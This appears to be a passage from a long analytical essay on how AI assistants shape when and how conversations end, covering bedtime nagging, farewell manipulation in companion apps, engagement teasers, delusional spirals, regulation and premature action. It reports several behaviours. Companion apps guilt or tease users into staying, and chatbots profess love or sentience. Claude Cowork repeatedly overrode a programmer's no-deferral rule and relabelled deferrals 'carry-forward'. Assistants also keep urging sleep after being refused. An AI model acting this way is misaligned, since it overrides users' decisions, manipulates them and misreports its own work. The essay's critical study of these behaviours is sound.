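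This kind of reminder depends on a clock, so it will not tell anyone to go to bed in the morning. The user also decides in advance how long is too long, and can change her mind. The bedtime messages were based on the model's guess about her situation, and she had no dependable way to turn them off.

It isn't clear that break reminders help people. Even if they shorten sessions, some of those sessions may have been worth continuing. A useful study would assign reminders at random and ask people the next day whether they were glad they had stopped. Research on human conversation suggests that the results would be mixed. In Mastroianni's survey, about half the people felt that their conversation had run too long, but a third never wanted it to end. If users of assistants differ as much, some would welcome a reminder sent to everyone, but many others would find it a nuisance. Letting people set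 their own reminders avoids much of this problem, though those who most need a reminder may be the least likely to set one.

Anthropic went further in the same month and gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. Mousicos (2025), in *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, reports that this was part of the company's work on model welfare, meaning the possible interests of the models. In tests before release, Anthropic had seen what it called apparent distress in Claude when people sought harmful content. Claude also tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when given the ability.

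Claude may end a conversation if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed. It must not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that the user can't send any more messages in a thread once Claude has ended it.

Ending an abusive conversation is a much stronger form of closure than a bedtime message, but in some ways it is easier to defend. Anthropic announced the conditions, and a user can see why the conversation is ending. Under the unpublished rules that Fable 5.1 described to Willison, it gives an abusive user a clear warning before ending the chat. If a user asks it to end the chat, it checks that they understand this is permanent. Nobody claims that ending an abusive conversation is for the user's own good, so the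 decision doesn't require knowing what is good for them. It rests instead on the controversial idea that a model may have interests to protect. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) reports that the company also banned sustained cruelty toward Claude in October 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no evidence Claude can suffer, but argued that the uncertainty called for caution.

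### The paternalism argument

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. The argument that Claude's bedtime messages are paternalistic is that an assistant usually doesn't know whether the user ought to stop, and that even if it did, the decision would be the user's.

The first part is strong when the advice is about sleep. Someone typing at three in the morning may be a nurse on a night shift, a traveller in another time zone, or someone who slept all afternoon, so an assistant that says "You're exhausted" is claiming far more than it can know. Anthropic seems to recognize the general problem. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* is an unofficial copy of two later prompts, and both contain a rule that Claude should avoid claims about a user's mental state and a statement that it cannot verify what users tell it about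 their situation.

Some reasons to stop are visible in the conversation, though. If the woman with the job offer has made the same two points four times, the assistant can see that, and it knows she has until Friday. It can say, "You've covered this ground already, and you don't have to decide tonight," without knowing the time. That is a better reason than "it's late" because she can check it herself. The argument about missing facts therefore counts against guesses about her body and her schedule, but not against every suggestion to stop.

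The second part of the argument is that the decision belongs to her. A single suggestion to stop seems to leave it with her, since she can ignore it and keep typing. Most people would think it odd to call it interference when a friend says "maybe sleep on it" once. This becomes less true each time the friend repeats it. By the third time, she has to defend a decision that was hers to make, and she still hasn't got the help she asked for.

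There is a fair argument for mentioning rest once, even when the assistant is unsure. A defender of Claude might answer that tired people are poor judges of how tired they are, and that preventing one bad decision is worth a few annoying messages. This doesn't support repeating the advice, because someone who has been told in the morning to go to bed will soon stop reading these messages, including one that is right.

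The stakes can be much higher when a user may be mentally unwell. In its published prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to watch for signs of mental health symptoms such as mania and to share its concerns openly, without "being infantilizing". People in a manic episode may go for days with little sleep, so bringing up sleep may be an important part of helping them. But pushing to end the conversation is risky when someone is in distress, because they may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Anthropic's rule against ending a chat with a person at risk reflects this concern. The assistant can say it is worried and suggest someone to call while continuing to reply.

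### One suggestion, repeated suggestions and a hidden motive

The four questions from the previous section separate cases that look similar on the screen. Suppose first that the assistant tells the woman once that she is going in circles and could leave the decision until tomorrow, and that it goes back to the job offer if she replies that she wants to finish tonight. This suggestion passes all four. As far as anyone can tell, it serves her goal of deciding well. The assistant has already stated its aim, its reasons are true and relevant, and it stops when refused.

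If the assistant had mistakenly told her that it was late, it would have given her a bad reason to stop. That would be an error, and tiresome if it happened often, but on most accounts it wouldn't be manipulation. On Noggle's early view, for example, an adviser who is sincere but mistaken isn't manipulating anyone.

Now suppose the assistant keeps telling her to sleep after she has said no. It may still be aiming at her welfare, and it is hiding nothing. But its third message gives no reason that the first didn't, and it doesn't stop when she refuses. If she mentioned that she had to drive at six in the morning, the assistant could reasonably bring up sleep once more. Without a new fact like that, the repetition can only work by wearing her down. This case is the closest match for what Claude's users described, and "nagging" describes it more accurately than "deceit".

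In the last case, which is hypothetical, a company short of computing power trains its assistant to send people to bed when its servers are busy. There is no good evidence that Anthropic did this. The assistant tells the woman, once and kindly, that she seems tired and should stop for the night. It passes the test on refusal because it drops the subject when she objects, but it fails the test on whose goal it serves because the message serves the company's. The message appeared because the servers were busy, and the assistant would have told her she seemed tired whether or not she was. This is the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes, and the influence is also hidden, as Susser and colleagues require for manipulation.

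If the assistant gave the true reason, the message would be "You should stop, because our servers are busy". Some people would gladly come back later if a company asked them openly. Others would keep working, and expressing concern about their tiredness instead takes that choice away from them. A reward that favours short conversations could train an assistant to express the same concern without anyone at the company intending it.

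## Keeping users from leaving

The break reminder that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 gives users two options. A large black button is labelled "keep chatting". The option to stop is small text that reads "This was helpful", which looks more like feedback on the reminder than an exit. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) use this pop-up as an example of a dark pattern, a design that benefits the provider by leading users to do what they would not otherwise choose. They wrote *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit.

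### From buttons to replies

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for website designs that trick visitors. One example is a cookie banner that takes one click to accept and several to decline. Some websites shame people who refuse an offer by labelling the decline button "No, I like paying full price". Social media companies later added autoplay and infinite scrolling, which remove the points where people might stop.

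A chatbot can do the same with the wording of its replies. Because a language model writes them, the replies may keep a user talking even if no one at the company planned it. Joshi and colleagues still count such replies as dark patterns because their concern is the effect on the user. They also note that only some platforms have these patterns, which suggests that companies' design choices matter even when a model produces the words.

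Joshi and colleagues reviewed earlier research and list 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, from disguised advertising to daily login rewards in Replika, a companion app. The list gives examples of what is possible, but it doesn't measure how common the patterns are or how they affect users. It is also broad enough to include follow-up suggestions, which they treat as a relative of infinite scrolling, although they acknowledge that chatbot users have to do something to get more. Their advice to designers is easier to accept. They recommend building in natural breaks, making it simple to leave, and showing people how much time they spend.

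### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer users a character to befriend, confide in or date. Most make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The figure was 11.8% for 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment with a companion built on GPT-4. Most people therefore leave without saying goodbye. The share rose above 50% in the longest conversations, but part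 of that rise may be because a long conversation has more places for one of the expressions to turn up.

Next, the researchers audited six of the most downloaded companion apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

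PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, for an average of 37.4%. Flourish, whose owner is a public benefit corporation, gave none, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The audit used simulated users but recorded the apps' real replies, so it shows how the apps treated a new user after a very short chat. Scripting the goodbye also avoided the problem that simulated users rarely leave on their own. But the audit can't show how often real users receive such replies, because most of them never say goodbye and some will have talked to the same character for months.

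GPT-4o's instructions may have raised the rate. The researchers told it to ask follow-up questions and keep the chat engaging, then had it leave after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural response to that. Still, the researchers tested Flourish the same way and it never tried to keep the user from leaving, so an abrupt exit doesn't make such a response inevitable.

Role-play also makes these cases harder to judge. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users may want a character such as a jealous vampire to object when they leave. That is a reasonable defence when the character objects within a story, but it is weaker when the user has said "I think I'll log off now", because logging off is not part of the story.

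### What happens when the app objects

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Everyone then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. People could leave immediately or carry on for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but did not tell them beforehand that they would.

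| Tactic | Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Time spent afterwards (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." (grabbing the user's arm) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
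| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

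All five lines kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The line that appealed to fear of missing out worked best by a wide margin. It raised the average number of messages by 3.37, more than 14 times the average after a friendly farewell, which seems to be the source of the "up to 14×" in the paper's abstract. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone writes anything after a friendly farewell. In absolute terms, the line kept people for about 82 extra seconds.

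People also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why those who got the hint stayed. For all five lines, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, which fits with people sending a quick protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

The researchers then read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each tactic. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people were polite, and 15% objected. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another, after Jessie grabbed their arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

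That politeness raises a doubt about the comparison. Schegloff and Sacks observed that goodbyes come in pairs. The friendly farewell completed the pair, but the manipulative lines did not, and some of them asked a question, so people may have replied partly out of ordinary manners. Testing a harmless open question, such as "Same time tomorrow?", would have shown how much of the effect comes from manners alone. Even if most of it does, an app that doesn't return a user's goodbye is still exploiting those manners.

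A second experiment tested the hint on 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population. The hint worked equally well whether they had talked to Jessie for five minutes or 15. People who got the hint were clearly more curious than people who got a friendly farewell, but expected to enjoy continuing about as much. The tactic therefore doesn't seem to depend on a relationship, so it could work just as well for an assistant that nobody thinks of as a friend.

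### What it costs the companies

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated their reactions on a 100-point scale. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it begged, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The more forceful tactics also made people much more willing to warn others about the app, and the arm-grabbing raised agreement that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 37. "You're leaving already?" did the company little harm, although people held it somewhat more liable.

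The hint about one more thing had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would conclude that it was the best tactic. But these results are people's predictions about an imaginary app, and real users might tire of the hint if it repeatedly led to nothing worth hearing.

De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an episode of a technology policy podcast (Karpas, 2026). His own data are less clear-cut. Readers in the last experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they did not hold it against the company. The manipulation may be easier to spot on the page than in a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas (2026) added that curiosity is less effective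 at keeping people when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. If so, the hint fails the test of being made explicit, because saying "I'm saying this so that you'll stay" would spoil it.

### ChatGPT's offers and teasers

ChatGPT can end any reply with a reason to continue, even when the user hasn't said goodbye. At first this was usually a direct question, like the "Want me to…" in TechRadar's account. Joshi and colleagues found that both ChatGPT and Claude often ended replies with follow-up questions or suggested next steps, and that teasers had appeared more recently. Their example from ChatGPT ends, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

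*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's 3 March announcement of a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, promised smoother conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Later that month, according to the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI promised in its release notes that teaser phrases such as "you'll never believe" and "if you want" would appear less often at the end of the model's replies. Reddit users had complained that the phrases were annoying and existed to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

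The speed of the change could mean that nobody at OpenAI had wanted the teasers, or that the company had liked them until people complained. Cutting back on certain phrases may not solve the problem, since a model can hold something back without using the phrase "if you want". Many sentences that begin that way are also useful.

A better test is whether the assistant could have given the content immediately. Suppose the woman with the job offer has asked what to check before signing, and the reply ends, "There's one clause that people often regret missing. If you want, I'll tell you what it is." She asked for this information, and naming the clause would have taken less space than offering to name it, but the assistant has made her send another message to get it. "If you want, I can draft the acceptance letter" is different because the letter would be a page long, she may not have decided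 to accept, and the assistant might need to know her start date.

The test needs adjusting for long answers. An assistant that explains the main points of a contract and offers to go through the rest could have included everything, but the user might not have wanted to read it. The test should instead be whether the offer tells her what she would get. If the assistant says "I can also go through the pension rules", she can decide whether she cares about pensions. But with "There's one thing most people overlook", she has to ask before she can decide, which is how Jessie's hint worked.

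Withholding information can be justified when the delay serves the person waiting for it. A tutor holds back the answer so that the pupil can try the problem, and a doctor may ask whether a patient wants to hear the prognosis before giving it.

A language model that hints at further information may not have any. It produces its reply a piece at a time, so it can promise "one thing most people overlook" without having settled on what the thing is. If the user asks, it has to come up with something. The same was true of Jessie, because the researchers had scripted the hint and left GPT-4 to improvise the rest. A teaser can therefore both prolong the conversation and make the model more likely to present an ordinary point as a revelation.

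De Freitas and colleagues did not test ChatGPT. Figures from Karnam and colleagues suggest that people with a task to finish may be harder to keep in a conversation than people chatting with an AI companion. But people who want advice are curious too, especially about their own questions.

### Delusional spirals

Some users don't want to leave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. About half involved pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that AI was sentient. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

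The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to label each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot flattered the user or claimed to have feelings. They estimated how much longer a conversation went on after a message with a given feature than after one without it, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation.

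Romance had one of the strongest associations with longer conversations. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The rest was more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot told users that their ideas were very significant.

These topics may keep people talking, but attachment to the chatbot could also explain both the messages and the length of the conversations. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely to say so and to stay up talking to it. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so, which suggests that it was often responding in kind. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations in their abstract, where they write that these topics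 "could promote or result from" excessive use. In their conclusion, they go further than the evidence does and write that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so we can't tell from it whether the same messages lengthen conversations for people who are well. Gemini's labels agreed with the researchers' majority verdict 77.9% of the time overall, but agreement was barely better than chance for messages in which the chatbot overstated its abilities. The finding that these messages also preceded longer conversations therefore deserves little weight.

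An experiment could show whether chatbots' claims of sentience lengthen conversations or long conversations lead to the claims. A company might stop its chatbot from claiming to be sentient for a random half of its users, then compare how long the two groups stayed. Nobody would need to be given a more dangerous chatbot than they already had. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots neither claim to be sentient nor profess love. That advice doesn't depend on what lengthens conversations, since an assistant has no good reason to tell a deluded person that it is alive and loves them.

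### Laws on companion chatbots

The companion-chatbot laws in force in New York and California do not ban manipulative farewells. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis centre. It also requires them to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025).

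Since January 2026, California's law has required companies to recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the law lacks those two states' stronger prohibitions on manipulative engagement techniques.

Washington's prohibition takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Oregon's law, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rule, set out in Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, protects only minors. Companies must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause a chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. BillTrack50, which summarises legislation, gives simulated distress as an example. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would presumably break this rule. It is much less clear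 whether "I want to say one more thing" would, because it works through curiosity rather than distress. Yet that message kept people in the experiments longest.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it would prohibit AI companions from using emotional appeals and flattery with users under 18. The governor has until the end of the year to decide on it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

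Karpas reports that most of the bills American states have considered rely on disclosure instead. Luria, who co-wrote the dark patterns report, objects that nearly all users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. The farewell experiments support her objection. The researchers had told everyone that Jessie was an AI, and many people still took care not to hurt its feelings when they said goodbye. None of them would have seen a reminder that appeared every three hours, because no session could last longer than about 25 minutes.

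## Moving to an answer or action too soon

An assistant can settle a question before the user has. This is the opposite mistake to that of a companion app that begs users to stay after they have finished a conversation. Suppose the woman with the job offer writes, "Help me reply to the company," and the assistant produces a warm acceptance letter with a start date. She may have wanted to ask for another week, but the assistant guessed her answer and wrote as if she had given it.

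The assistant could arrive at the same letter more gradually. It might ask what salary she needs and drop the subject when she says she is "flexible", although she said so only because she has no idea what such jobs pay. Or it might ask whether to send the letter now or in the morning, when both options mean taking the job.

### Answering with half the facts

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model receives a task in pieces. They split up 600 instructions from existing tests. In one, the model has to work out when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user gives the other facts later, at most one per message.

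Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models to compare giving an instruction all at once with giving it one piece at a time. The tasks included maths problems, Python programs, database queries and summaries of documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

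The models could still do the tasks. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues think models fill in missing details with guesses, attempt a full answer and then rely on it too much. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes the same process, in which a detail the model invented early can persist for several turns and lead to a wrong final answer.

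Laban and colleagues also compared conversations on the maths and programming tasks by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The other four tasks couldn't be compared this way because models usually attempted an answer immediately.

This gap probably overstates the harm of answering early. Each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so when the model's first attempt was correct, that turn was also the last. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, they would have counted that attempt as late even if it came after only a few turns.

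Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly whether a model's early guesses make its final answer worse. They took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 51% of the failures but made 15% of the correct answers wrong. The model got much better at writing commands to other software but worse at writing programs, perhaps because its earlier drafts contained useful work. Some of the failures may have been corrected just because the model had a second try. Early answers therefore seem to be only part of the problem.

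Newer models still have this weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban and his team repeated the test on more recent models and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. When Li and colleagues tested five models, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by amounts ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look things up.

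Training can change this habit. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training a small Llama model to hold back its answer raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

Laban and colleagues believe their test underestimates the problem, because their simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed, and real users often don't. In an earlier study the paper cites, people trying to convey a complete instruction through a chat interface included all of it only 34% of the time. But real users can also object when an answer rests on a wrong guess, which would help the model recover.

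### When "flexible" means "I don't know"

The users in those tests had all the facts from the start. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) considers people who don't yet know what they want. Someone buying her first hiking boots can give her size and budget. Lug depth affects the ground she can safely walk on, but asking her about it is no use if she has never heard of it.

Saracay and colleagues borrow from economics a distinction between three kinds of product features: those people can judge immediately, such as price; those they can judge only after seeing examples; and those somebody has to explain. To check that it fits real shoppers, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and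 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, in which a simulated shopper is looking for a particular item of clothing, film or book. The target comes from a real person's purchases or ratings, but the shopper starts out aware of only a few of the features that matter. The shopper becomes aware of each of the others only when the assistant asks about it, shows it or explains it, depending on the feature. The assistant has up to five turns to talk to the shopper, then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the target.

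Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper discover them. In the second case, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories.

The two larger commercial models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, tended to cut the conversation short and put more effort into searching. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. Saracay and colleagues call this tendency "execution bias".

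In one transcript, a shopper asks GPT-5.2 for a medium dress with a simple round neck. The assistant shows her four dresses and asks about length, sleeves, colour and anything she wants to rule out. She wants a short one, but isn't sure about sleeves and is "pretty flexible on color". GPT-5.2 confirms that two of the dresses match her request, summarises it with sleeves and colour marked as open, and says it is ready to start its research if the summary is accurate.

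That would be a reasonable reply to many real shoppers, since some people who say they are flexible mean it or want the assistant to choose. In this benchmark, however, the researchers had told the simulated shopper to say it was open to anything, or didn't know yet, whenever it had no preference on record. A shopper that said it was flexible could therefore still have a preference it had not yet discovered. Asking about sleeves again would not have helped, but showing it the same dress with long and short sleeves might have.

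The results don't show that stopping early was the main problem. GPT-5.2 stopped early but still had the best score of the five models on clothes, at 56%. On films, it scored 21%, while GPT-4.1-mini, which typically used all five turns, scored 46%. But even with complete information, GPT-5.2 scored only 31% on films. The researchers had also reminded the models that users have limited attention, which may have encouraged them to finish quickly.

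### The Fantasia argument

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that assistants are wrong to treat a prompt as a complete statement of what someone wants. They call the resulting failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, then falls asleep while it floods the room.

They argue that people start complicated tasks with a vague aim and work out the details as they go. But people often turn to an assistant before the aim is clear and phrase their request as an order. An assistant trained to follow instructions carries it out and makes the remaining choices itself. The user may then have to redo the work. She may also be satisfied at first with something that doesn't serve her longer-term goals, or find it hard to think past the assistant's first suggestion.

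In one case, Jo and colleagues asked CollabLLM, a research system trained to collaborate over many turns, for advice for a person who kept putting off their maths homework. CollabLLM asked what was making the person lose focus. Jo and colleagues then added that the person was a doctoral student with clinical depression and a very full schedule, who had to graduate that semester. This time CollabLLM offered reassurance and a list of productivity techniques, such as working in short timed sessions. It asked less than before, although it still didn't know whether the student was exhausted, anxious or confused by the maths. Jo and colleagues would have preferred it to ask a few questions about that, then help the student plan a small first step.

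The cases illustrate the argument but are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Jo and colleagues wrote all eleven cases, ran them on two research systems instead of commercial assistants, and judged the results themselves.

Their argument also needs qualifying, because people can find out what they want by seeing a draft. The sweater shoppers often formed a preference only after seeing examples. A writer who dislikes an assistant's opening paragraph may learn from it what she wanted to say. The danger is greater when the assistant presents a finished essay and she has no reason to think it could be written differently. Two short, contrasting openings would leave more of the choice to her.

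Jo and colleagues propose to measure premature action by multiplying three things at each turn: how firmly the assistant commits to one version, how unclear the user still is, and how much revision follows. The product is zero if the user already knew what she wanted, but also if she accepts a bad choice and never revises it. They have a separate measure for the second case, which compares her satisfaction at the end of the conversation with how satisfied she is later, but researchers have to go back and ask her.

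### A coding assistant that kept pushing to ship

A programmer writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes spending a month arguing with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which was planning work on an open-source project and passing instructions to a second AI agent. The project had no deadline, and the programmer had told Cowork that every outstanding fix would go into the current version, 1.5.6, before anyone started another.

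Cowork kept proposing to release what was ready and leave the rest for later. In one message, it quoted the rule against deferring anything and still listed some problems as acceptable to defer to version 1.5.7, so it had not lost track of the rule. The programmer had Cowork search about six weeks of chat history, and it found more than a dozen such incidents. In five of them, the rule was in the conversation.

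The programmer describes another occasion when Cowork treated an unanswered question as a decision. Cowork said it would defer two problems unless the programmer wanted them fixed now, but it recorded both as deferred in the same reply.

Arguing about the wording did not help. Cowork began to call its postponements "carry-forward", and when the programmer asked what that meant, it replied that it had been inventing a future release to put work into. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 problems from a code review. The programmer later noticed that whenever Cowork offered a choice, every option was something for Cowork to do next, and none was to wait.

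The programmer also banned closing offers that began "want me to", but dropped the ban within a day, expecting the model to reword the offers. A broader rule seems to have worked better. It told the model that a finished reply could end without proposing another step or leaving one waiting for approval, and the old pattern did not return over hundreds of turns. The programmer admits that some of the improvement may come from having learned to spot and avoid the pattern, and has seen similar pressure in other work.

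### Why a model's explanation of itself is weak evidence

When the programmer asked Cowork to review what had gone wrong, it wrote that it had felt a self-imposed "velocity pressure" to deliver quickly. This explanation is poor evidence of the actual cause.

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows what came before. It cannot look up the calculations that led to an earlier reply. The programmer cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models toward particular answers and then had them explain their reasoning. The models gave plausible reasons that did not mention the bias.

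The wording of a question can also shape the explanation. The programmer then asked what was "causing you to keep putting velocity pressure on me", which assumes the pressure existed. To limit this problem, the programmer invited Cowork to disagree, and it rejected one theory about the cause. It also had to separate what it could check by rereading the conversation from what it was guessing. This was sensible, because the transcript shows that it deferred 11 problems but can't show whether it felt anything.

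A model in a fresh chat then read the transcript and suggested a broader label, "continuation pressure", for the habit of always having another action ready. It had the advantage of having no earlier replies to defend, but it too was inferring a cause from text. The programmer could get better evidence by running the same code review many times, with and without version numbers in the instructions, and counting the deferrals. If the deferrals stopped when the numbers were removed, the numbers were probably causing them, whatever the model wrote about pressure.

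### Poor inference or manipulation

Most of the failures in this section are mistakes about what the user wants rather than attempts to manipulate them. Guessing that Jay needs ten snowballs is not an attempt to persuade anyone, and GPT-5.2 had nothing to gain from leaving the shopper's choice of sleeves undecided.

Manipulation would look more systematic. Testers can check for it by repeatedly changing the facts of the job offer. If the assistant's errors sometimes favour accepting and sometimes favour staying, that suggests it is bad at guessing. If the errors nearly always favour accepting, someone should look for an instruction or a reward that explains the pattern.

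Cowork is a harder case because its mistakes leaned one way, toward closing the release, and continued after the programmer refused. Carroll and colleagues might count such a systematic pattern as intent. But most of its proposals were open nagging, like Claude's bedtime messages. Calling a postponement "carry-forward" comes closer to deceit, because it made breaking the rule look like ordinary bookkeeping.

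An assistant that guesses badly should do better if the user tells it more about herself, but a manipulative assistant could use the same information to push her harder.

Even an honest mistake by the assistant can settle a choice that the user never made. The woman may send the acceptance letter if it reads well and it is late. The two deferred bugs would have stayed in the release if the programmer had not read to the end of the message. In both cases the assistant's guess takes effect unless the user notices it, and users who had not realised there was a choice to make are the least likely to notice.

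### When a question is worth its cost

Assistants could ask more questions before answering, but people use them to save effort. Jo and colleagues acknowledge research showing that users prefer quick answers and prompts that take little work, and they accept that making people reflect can be paternalistic. Some of the questions in their own cases are tiresome. For example, when a user asked for help improving a paragraph about a girl playing football, Star-Gate, a system trained to ask clarifying questions, asked about the user's background, interests and social life.

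They express the trade-off as a sum that the assistant should make as small as possible:

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of asking

The burden of asking includes the user's impatience, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives to it. A question is worth asking if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

Suppose there is a one in four chance that the assistant has misunderstood what kind of letter the woman wants, and that a wrong letter would waste four minutes of her time. The expected loss is one minute, so a question that settles the matter in 15 seconds is worth asking if only her time matters. If she could spot and fix the mistake in ten seconds, the expected loss would fall to 2.5 seconds, and the assistant should just write the letter. But if the assistant can also send the letter, a wrong guess could lose her the chance to negotiate, so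 it should ask even if it is fairly sure. Jo and colleagues give a similar warning about assistants that send emails or make purchases, because some of those actions can't be undone.

Real cases are harder because nobody knows these numbers. Jo and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure how bad a wrong response is. The formula also leaves the developer to decide how much weight to give the user's patience, though users differ a good deal.

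CoShop gives some evidence that questions are much more useful when the user already knows the answer. In a version where the shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time, not far below its average of about 63% with full information from the start. With shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features, its success rate fell to 28%. Sonnet 4.6 gained less from asking questions, reaching only 51% with shoppers who could answer anything, compared with 94% when it had full information.

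An assistant can ask many questions and still start work too soon if it asks about the wrong things. Some questions take up the user's time without giving the assistant new information. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already stated. When one shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt, GPT-5.2 sent a message containing eight questions that began "Are you still set on", including whether the shopper still wanted no hood.

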